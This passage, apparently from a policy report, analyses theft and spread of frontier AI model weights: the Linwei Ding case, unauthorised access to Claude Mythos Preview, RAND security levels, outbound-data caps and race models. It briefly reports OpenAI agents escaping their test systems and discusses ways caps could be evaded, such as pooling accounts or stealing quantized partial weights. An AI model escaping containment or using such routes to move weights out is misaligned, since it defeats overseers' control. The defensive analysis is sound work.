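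In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him on the seven espionage counts. Chhabria had seen no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

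In late 2023, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. But the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what he knew or intended earlier, between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the files.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Each count carried up to ten years, but the standard sentencing range for his case was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. In October, the Justice Department was appealing the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over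 US AI trade-secret theft*.

The US State Department went further than the court on 19 October, when it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up investor) and three related companies. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

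The theft probably did not leave defenders with less time. Even with Google's designs, a company would have to obtain thousands of chips, build a data centre and train a model. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A defence lawyer would be expected to say this, but there is no public evidence that Zhisuan trained a model near the frontier.

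Competition seems to have made the files more valuable to Ding. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That pitch would have been worth little without investors eager to fund AI in China.

It is less clear that competition prompted the theft. Ding began uploading files six months before ChatGPT came out and more than four months before the United States restricted China's access to the most powerful chips. Around June 2022, shortly after the first upload, he began talks about becoming chief technology officer of another Chinese start-up. He may have been hoping for such an offer, but engineers also take files from employers in industries with no comparable race.

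### OpenAI's forum and xAI's former staff

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. OpenAI's executives had told staff about the breach in April 2023 but decided not to announce it publicly because no customer data had been taken. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

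OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but nobody outside the company has been able to check. It is also unclear how useful the stolen discussions were. A good description of a training method can save a rival months of failed experiments, but a forum may consist mostly of half-finished ideas. The available information doesn't show whether competition had anything to do with the break-in.

The dispute between Elon Musk's company xAI and OpenAI arises from competition for staff. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI employees to get trade secrets, including source code and plans for running data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because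 she found that it described what departing employees had done and not misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

The complaint is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI obtained anything. But such accusations can be well founded, as an earlier dispute shows. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in January 2016 to found a company, which Uber bought that year. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret.

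Lawsuits reveal only part of the knowledge that moves between companies when people change jobs. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed can lawfully use much of that experience at a new employer. The more companies compete for the same few hundred researchers, the more this knowledge spreads, and no log records it. This knowledge mostly helps companies already close to the frontier, because a criminal group couldn't do much with advice on training a very large model.

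### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its programme for selected organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group, which communicated through a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they had help from two other sources. One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group also knew something of Anthropic's past practices from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, which supplies training services to AI developers. The Mercor break-in thus made the later one at Anthropic's supplier easier, although nobody took weights in either.

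The group had used the model ever since and still had access when Bloomberg published its story later that month. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that its own core systems were affected.

This group got access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced. If they had been criminals, they could have started looking for flaws on the same day as the defenders Anthropic had chosen. But Anthropic still held the weights and could cut off the group's access once it found out. The person who leaked LLaMA gave everyone else a permanent copy, which this group couldn't do.

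Anthropic was deliberately holding Mythos Preview back, so competition hadn't led it to release the model widely. Rapid growth may have made the company depend more on contractors, each of whom is another route to unauthorized access. That is a guess, and a company with no rivals would probably use contractors too.

### Why the lack of reported state theft proves little

These cases give a lopsided picture of how models spread. Posting weights online reveals the leak, but an intelligence service that steals weights has good reason to keep quiet, because a developer that learns others have its model may repair its security, warn the government or change its plans. The developer may never notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

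Even a developer that notices a theft may not tell the public. The intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. Governments also withhold information, and the House committee's November 2026 report on Chinese AI has a classified annex.

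A rough calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose that someone puts the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights at 30%. Suppose also that the victim would notice such a theft half the time, and that 40% of noticed thefts would become public. Only 20% of thefts would then ever be reported. If there had been a theft, the chance of hearing nothing would be 80%, and without one it would be 100%. After hearing nothing, the person should lower the estimate to

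(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 26%.

The starting figures are invented, but the lack of public reports lowers the estimate only slightly unless most thefts become public. It is somewhat stronger evidence against many thefts than against one, because each theft is another chance for someone to notice and talk.

American officials have had good reason to publicise any Chinese theft of weights they could prove. In September 2026 the security agencies named six Chinese companies, but accused them of distillation rather than stealing weights. The agencies may know of no such theft, or they may be keeping one secret to protect their sources.

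Congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, has written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally. Alper writes that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. If the companies answer and Khanna publishes the results, outsiders will at least learn how many attempts the companies have detected.

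The absence of public copies is much better evidence. If somebody had posted the weights of a leading closed model, thousands of people would probably have downloaded and tested them within days, as they did with LLaMA. If outsiders would notice 95% of such leaks, the same calculation lowers a starting estimate of 30% to about 2%. Defenders can therefore be fairly confident that ordinary criminals can't download a stolen frontier model from a public site, though a state or a well-organised gang might be using one privately.

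A copy held in private may later become public. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had apparently obtained from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later, attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the tools became public, but many organisations had not installed it.

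## Assessing whether a developer's security would stop a theft of weights

An outsider can assess a developer's security by comparing its defences with what a given attacker is able to do. Past thefts are a poor guide to whether the next one would succeed, because developers change their defences and the most capable thieves are rarely discovered. The usual scale for the comparison comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. For each class it described a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop those attackers.

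### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and the developer's own staff | No direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of security |
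| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations, of which a top state can run over 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except those serving users; eight layers |

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, taking over credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

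Good protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so one can rate a developer by the lowest level it reaches in any category. For example, a company that keeps its weights in a guarded data centre with the hardware limits of SL4 doesn't meet even SL2 if a researcher has a copy on a laptop.

The scale is less reliable at its higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND's estimates also cover only what attackers can do in a single operation, so an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance than they suggest.

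A developer's security rating can fall as attackers become more capable, even if its defences stay the same. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that AI models that let an unskilled person compromise an entire business network could spread within a year. A petty criminal with such a model might be as dangerous as a crime syndicate is now, and defences rated SL2 today would no longer be enough to stop him. The spread of one hacking model could therefore make later models easier to steal.

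### Where developers stand

Probably no developer can yet stop a leading state that makes the theft a top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that this level of security, SL5, was not currently possible, and that some of the work could take years. A year later Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, still thought the United States was years away from protecting AI systems from hostile states. He proposed a government-led effort over two to three years, and estimated that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, focuses on facilities and hardware because developers must plan them years in advance.

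Little public information exists about the lower levels. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the non-profit Far.ai, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that nobody states this publicly. The speaker also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Any company that allows this is below SL2, so the estimate may be too high.

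In July 2026 RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Both could be right, since a company can have good basic security and still be far from able to stop a state from stealing its weights.

Developers' plans show how much security they are aiming for. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to use SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or employees. Nevo also says OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was arguing for more spending on security, and a company may do more than it promises.

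Since May 2025, Anthropic's main standard, ASL-3, has not required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, according to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). RAND's SL3 covers insiders more broadly, so ASL-3 seems to fall short of SL3 on insider threats, even if Anthropic meets SL3 in other respects.

In July 2026, OpenAI's test systems failed to contain the company's own agents, but those systems may be separate from the ones that guard its model weights.

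On this evidence, a leading developer's security in 2026 is probably around SL2 or SL3. It would stop most opportunists and might stop organised criminals, but a determined state could probably steal the weights.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic narrowed its security promise in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic explained that the biological and chemical dangers it had in mind arise when large numbers of people have a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that gets past a model's refusals than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

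This reasoning gives too little weight to the LLaMA leak, in which one person with access gave the model to everyone. There is no public evidence that competition prompted the change. Given the timing, Anthropic may have wanted a standard it could meet by the launch, or it may just have been settling the details before it had to apply them.

Competition clearly affected the next change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that if a model passed a certain level of capability, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards, including against weight theft.

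Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy only recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could help capable teams make new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

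Anthropic's explanation was that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promised to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, but only in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes the lead is significant.
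- Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival catches up. This is the best documentary evidence that race pressure can weaken a security commitment. It doesn't show that Anthropic's actual security got worse, because the new policy didn't require the company to remove any protection. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it said it would "strongly consider" doing so.

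In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

### What hurry could do to security

A company in a hurry may give more people access to its weights because waiting for permission slows work down. At SL3, RAND would let 20 people make copies, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through a system that limits what comes out. Some of its experts said weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

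There is no public evidence that rivalry has raised these numbers at any developer. Growth can also lead a company to restrict access. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show its complete risk reports to all regular staff and set a minimum of 200 readers instead, partly because the company was growing. This change covered reports rather than weights, but the same concern applies to both.

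Growth also multiplies copies of the weights, because a company that serves more customers usually runs its model in more data centres. RAND includes less secure copies among its 38 routes to stealing weights, though there is no public case of a thief taking a frontier model this way. Under SL2, researchers may copy weights to other servers without recording each copy, provided that every copy has the same protections. SL3 restricts the weights to a few centrally managed places. Competition explains only part of this growth, since a monopoly with as many customers would need about as many machines.

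There is better evidence that security hinders researchers. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. A researcher who has to finish an experiment before a rival does has a reason to keep using that software. The copies on laptops suggest that researchers have sometimes chosen convenience over security, but they might have done so without a race.

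Isolation work is probably the easiest to postpone, because it takes years and brings in no customers. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage unless other leading companies do the same. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology likewise says that reaching SL5 is difficult partly because a company must also stay productive and competitive. Anthropic admits that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

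The people who made these statements know the industry, which makes the incentive credible, but none of them identifies a project that a company put off because of a rival. Isolation would be hard even without a race. A speaker in *The AI Security Landscape* points out that some leading AI developers are essentially start-ups whose product has to be online and open to the whole world, whereas a secret weapons programme can work in isolation.

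### Why rivalry also pays for protection

A closed developer's weights are among its most valuable assets, so a developer that fears its rivals has good reason to guard them. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it kept control of its weights and source code by giving outsiders its most capable models only through its service. Mistral's early customer had its own copy of a model, which an employee could leak.

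The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up a security overhaul after DeepSeek released R1 that January. The company restricted which staff could see sensitive algorithms and new products, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. This is good evidence that a rival's success can lead a developer to improve its security.

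A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and cause $20 billion in damage to other people, and that a more secure facility would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. The facility is worth $100 million to the developer (5% of $2 billion) and $1.1 billion to everyone together (5% of $22 billion). If it costs $500 million, the developer has no financial reason to build it.

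In a close race, a company loses more if a rival gets its weights, but it also loses more from any measure that slows its researchers. Rivalry therefore probably encourages cheap, quick protections and discourages those that slow research. This fits developers' apparent progress on the lower security levels but not on SL5, although SL5 would be difficult for anyone to reach. OpenAI's use of offline computers suggests that rivalry can sometimes motivate isolation too.

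### Slowing the removal of a trillion weights

Limits on outgoing data are one of the more promising protections, because a frontier model is a very large file. A model with 1 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the system that stores it lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day, removing the whole file takes

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days.

That is more than two and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the size of the file.

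| What the thief needs | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days |
| A 4-bit copy | 500 GB | 500 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 GB | 125 days |
| A tenth of the file | 100 GB | 100 days |

A cap on outbound data protects defenders' preparation time if it makes copying the weights out take longer than open-weight models need to catch up, which has recently been four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the thief needs 100 gigabytes, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day would make the theft take just over three months, which is too short. A cap of about half a gigabyte a day would make it take nearly seven months.

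The cap also has to limit all accounts combined. RAND suggests that a developer could give each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker would need 100 months to remove 100 gigabytes through one account, but only two months through all 50. The developer also has to notice the theft before it is complete. Google took more than 18 months to discover Linwei Ding's uploads, which is long enough to remove the whole 4-bit copy at 1 gigabyte a day.

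A 1-gigabyte cap on outgoing data would allow only about 250 million tokens of text, at roughly 4 bytes each. At $40 per million tokens, that is $10,000 worth of answers. A service that sends 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million users has to send out 400 gigabytes a day, and if weights could leave by the same channel, a terabyte of them would be gone in two and a half days. The developer therefore has to exempt customers' answers from the cap, send them through a separate channel that passes only text, and watch that channel for output that doesn't read like text.

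The cap would restrict researchers more. If a model represents each token internally by 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, saving those numbers for a million tokens produces 20 gigabytes, which is the whole company's allowance for 20 days. Researchers could stay under the cap by analysing the data inside the protected system and taking out only the results.

A developer opening a new data centre needs to send it a full copy of the weights and cannot wait 1,000 days for the transfer. RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy. A fast-growing company will often need these exceptions to the cap, and a thief could try to exploit them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3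 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit outgoing data, so at least one leading developer considered the idea practical.

A limit on network traffic won't stop someone who carries a drive out of the building or finds another copy elsewhere. If software enforces the limit, an attacker who takes control of that software can switch it off, which is why RAND wants the limit built into the hardware at SL4. The limit also does little to protect small models. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and an attacker could transfer it out in two weeks without exceeding the limit.

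Training methods take up even less space. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a thief can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Distillation needs only the model's answers, which the cap has to let through. A cap also wouldn't have stopped the outsiders who got access to Claude Mythos Preview, since they used the model without taking its weights.

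## Estimating the preparation time and the part competition takes from it

A capability that first appears in a closed model stays contained until an open-weight model matches it or someone steals or leaks the closed model's weights. Imitation doesn't need a separate term, because its effect is to make the open-weight match happen sooner.

### Combining the routes

If a match and a theft are independent, the chance that the capability is still contained t months after the closed model's release is

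P(contained at t) = P(no match by t) × P(no theft by t)

The inputs below are illustrative, though the median is in line with the lags that evaluators have measured on cyber tasks:

- The median time to a match is 6.5 months.
- The spread is 0.4. The time to a match follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the spread is the standard deviation of that curve. There is about a two-thirds chance that the match comes between 4.4 and 9.7 months after release.
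- The chance of a theft or leak is 10% a year.

With Φ(z) as the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the chances at six months are

P(no match) = 1 − Φ(ln(6/6.5) / 0.4) ≈ 58%

P(no theft) = 0.9^(6/12) ≈ 95%

P(contained) ≈ 0.58 × 0.95 ≈ 55%

If leading developers blocked imitation completely, and this raised the median time to a match to nine months, there would be an 84% chance of no match by six months and about an 80% chance of containment.

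Defenders who need to be fairly sure of finishing in time have much less time than the median. In the original example, the capability has an even chance of staying contained for 6.3 months, but a 90% chance for only 3.6 months. Blocking imitation would add 2.3 months to the median but only 1.2 months for a defender who wants 90% confidence. All these times run from the closed model's release, so defenders have to adjust them for the date they learn of the capability and the time attackers need to set up the open-weight model.

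A match and a theft may not be independent, since a thief who takes training methods as well as weights could help a rival build a matching model. But this hardly affects the result. With a 58% chance of no match and a 95% chance of no theft, the chance of containment must be between 53% and 58%, however the two events are linked.

### Changing the inputs

| Change to the example | Contained at 3 months | At 6 months | At 12 months |
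|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 55% | 6% |
| Median time to a match is 4 months | 74% | 15% | Under 1% |
| Median time to a match is 9 months | 97% | 80% | 21% |
| Spread is 0.8 | 81% | 51% | 20% |
| No chance of theft | 97% | 58% | 6% |
| 40% yearly chance of theft | 86% | 45% | 4% |

The median time to a match has the largest effect on the chance of containment. Published lags range from two to ten months, and moving the median from four to nine months raises the chance of containment at six months from 15% to 80%. Better estimates of the lag for one particular skill would therefore help defenders more than better estimates of theft.

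A wider spread hardly changes the result at six months, but it makes an early match much more likely. With a spread of 0.8, the chance that the capability has escaped within three months rises from 5% to 19%. GLM-5.3's sudden progress at building attacks is a reason to allow for a wide spread.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution of arrival times. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also takes the earliest of several routes, but gives each a constant rate, so that as long as no substitute has arrived, the chance of one arriving in the next month stays the same. If a match had a constant rate and the same median of 6.5 months, it would have a 10% chance of arriving in the first month and a 27% chance in the first three. That seems too high when a follower still has to train a model, although some followers will have started before the leader's release. A constant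 rate makes more sense for theft, since a thief can succeed at any time.

### Public access and access by one state

Theft adds little to public access because a state that steals a model will probably keep it secret. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stolen or leaked weights have a 1% chance per year of appearing online, and that one determined state has a 40% chance per year of stealing the weights. After three months, the public would have a 3% chance of having the capability, nearly all of it from the possibility that an open-weight model has matched it. The state would have a 14% chance, mostly from theft.

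The difference is larger for a skill that followers find hard to reproduce. If followers took a median of two years to match it, the public would have about a 5% chance of access after one year, and the state about 42%. Defences against distillation would do almost nothing to keep such a skill from that state.

A state may also have the model before the public knows about it, since it can steal the weights as soon as they exist. If the developer tests the model internally for three months, the state in this example has a 12% chance of holding a copy on the day of release. People protecting military networks can't ignore this risk, though it is mostly irrelevant to those protecting a hospital from criminals.

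Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. In his baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so after a year 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have one. He chose these rates to explore the problem and did not measure them, but they show how a closed model could hold back defenders more than a well-funded attacker. Withholding delays opportunistic criminals most, because they have hardly any other route.

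### Spread that needs no race

Capabilities would spread even if developers ignored their rivals, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the falling cost to better chips, which do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms, which need fewer calculations. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

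This has two effects. Reaching a given level of capability takes less money each year, so more developers can do it (the access effect). The same money also buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders improve too and usually find the next capability first (the performance effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) described the same two effects earlier for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

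A leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely even as each of its capabilities spreads to others. The access effect matters more for defenders, because a capability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when the leader has a better one.

The fall in cost gives a rough idea of how long a follower would need without copying anyone. A drop from $1,000 to $5 in four years means the cost halved about every six months. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 case study by Ben Cottier, estimates that the final training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $12 million in computing, and that Meta's replica, OPT-175B, cost $1.7 million two years later. At that rate, the cost halved about every eight and a half months. Cottier's range for GPT-3's cost is $5 million to $33 million, so the halving time could be anywhere from about 6 to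 15 months.

| Follower's budget, compared with the leader's | Delay at the image program's rate | Delay at GPT-3's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 months | 8–9 months |
| A quarter | 13 months | 17 months |
| A tenth | 21 months | 28 months |

Recent open-weight models have trailed the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If their developers spend half as much as the leaders on training, falling costs could explain most or all of how quickly they follow. If they spend a quarter as much, their models are arriving 6 to 13 months sooner than falling costs alone can explain, and something else must be helping them, such as distillation, published research or faster gains in efficiency since 2022. Reliable figures for the training budgets of companies like Moonshot and Z.ai would give a more precise estimate of how much competition might explain.

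Pilz and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which every developer's spending stays constant and all developers benefit equally from new methods. They then relax both assumptions, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their advances to themselves.

Race pressure to spend more can lengthen or shorten preparation time, depending on who spends. If a leader doubles its budget and followers' budgets stay the same, a new capability appears earlier but spreads on the same date, so defenders get more time to prepare. If followers double their budgets to keep up, the capability spreads six to nine months sooner. Competition also contributes to efficiency gains, because companies develop better chips and algorithms partly to beat one another.

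### How GPT-3's capabilities reached other developers

GPT-3 spread slowly by current standards. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for the weights. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately.

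The main obstacle for most followers was getting enough computing power, and the second was finding engineers who had trained models as large as GPT-3. Google and DeepMind already had the computing power and the engineers. According to Cottier, they didn't know how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. They built their own once OpenAI had shown this.

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or the research behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Estimates of how much time a disclosure saved competitors are rare, but Cottier warns that many of his figures are very uncertain and that his cases all come from one narrow field. GPT-3 was also a surprising advance, whereas every developer now expects larger models and more reinforcement learning to help. News of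 a rival's success therefore probably saves less time than it did in 2020.

Smaller disclosures saved less time. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, copied GPT-3's published training settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks shortened its project by about a month. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. A rich company can more easily replace missing information with its own work.

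It isn't clear that competition caused these disclosures. Cottier thinks OpenAI may have published earlier than was necessary to be first, but he lacks the evidence to be confident. He also estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Scientists publish for credit and to share knowledge even without a commercial race.

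### The race model and what it leaves out

The idea that racing makes AI developers careless has an influential formal version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety).
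- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

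s = μ / (en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less caution because each has a smaller chance of winning, and therefore expects to lose less from making its own AI dangerous.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader looks at its lead over the second team, Δ, and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. A leader far ahead can afford to be careful. A leader with a rival close behind can't, and more teams make a close rival more likely. For μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

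| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

However, extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

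The result about knowledge of rivals depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race between two states and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, and this outweighs the extra danger when they discover a narrow one. AI companies release models several times a year and a company in second place keeps many of its customers, so the market seems closer to the version with luck.

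The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also act simultaneously, so none can respond to another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose when to stop developing. If a firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, it can safely stop too, which limits how far the race goes. If firms learn this too slowly, both may continue until disaster. But learning it faster doesn't always help, because firms that only partly trust each other may each wait for the other to stop first.

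None of these models shows that racing spreads capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the race ends when one team succeeds. Nobody publishes weights, copies the winner or steals from it, and the disaster comes from the winner's own AI rather than from misuse of a copy. One could treat s as spending on security or willingness to keep weights closed, but the winner in their version bears the full harm of a disaster, whereas the harm from a published AI model falls mostly on other people. A company that has lost the race can also gain by giving its AI model away, which their version doesn't include.

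Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found no support for either of its preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make players safer, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern came from a post hoc analysis of 338 players, in which those whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had nearly double the odds of making one too. The effect of falling behind was weaker and was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. By contrast, the theoretical study *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state lagging behind a moderately hostile rival won't use a risky technology until it catches up.

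### Effects that pull in opposite directions

Competition also makes developers more secretive, which slows followers down. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues link this industry-wide change to competitive advantage and concern about misuse. Cottier had estimated a 70% chance that the leading developers would become more closed, and expected their motives to be protecting their lead and intellectual property, avoiding regulation and limiting misuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also expects racing to promote secrecy, and warns that this makes it harder to debate the risks publicly.

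Secrecy helps defenders only if it delays followers by more than it delays the warning. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but published its paper only a year later, so most outsiders didn't know about the model during that year. If secrecy delays a matching open-weight model by three months and the warning by one, defenders gain two months, but they lose two if those delays are reversed.

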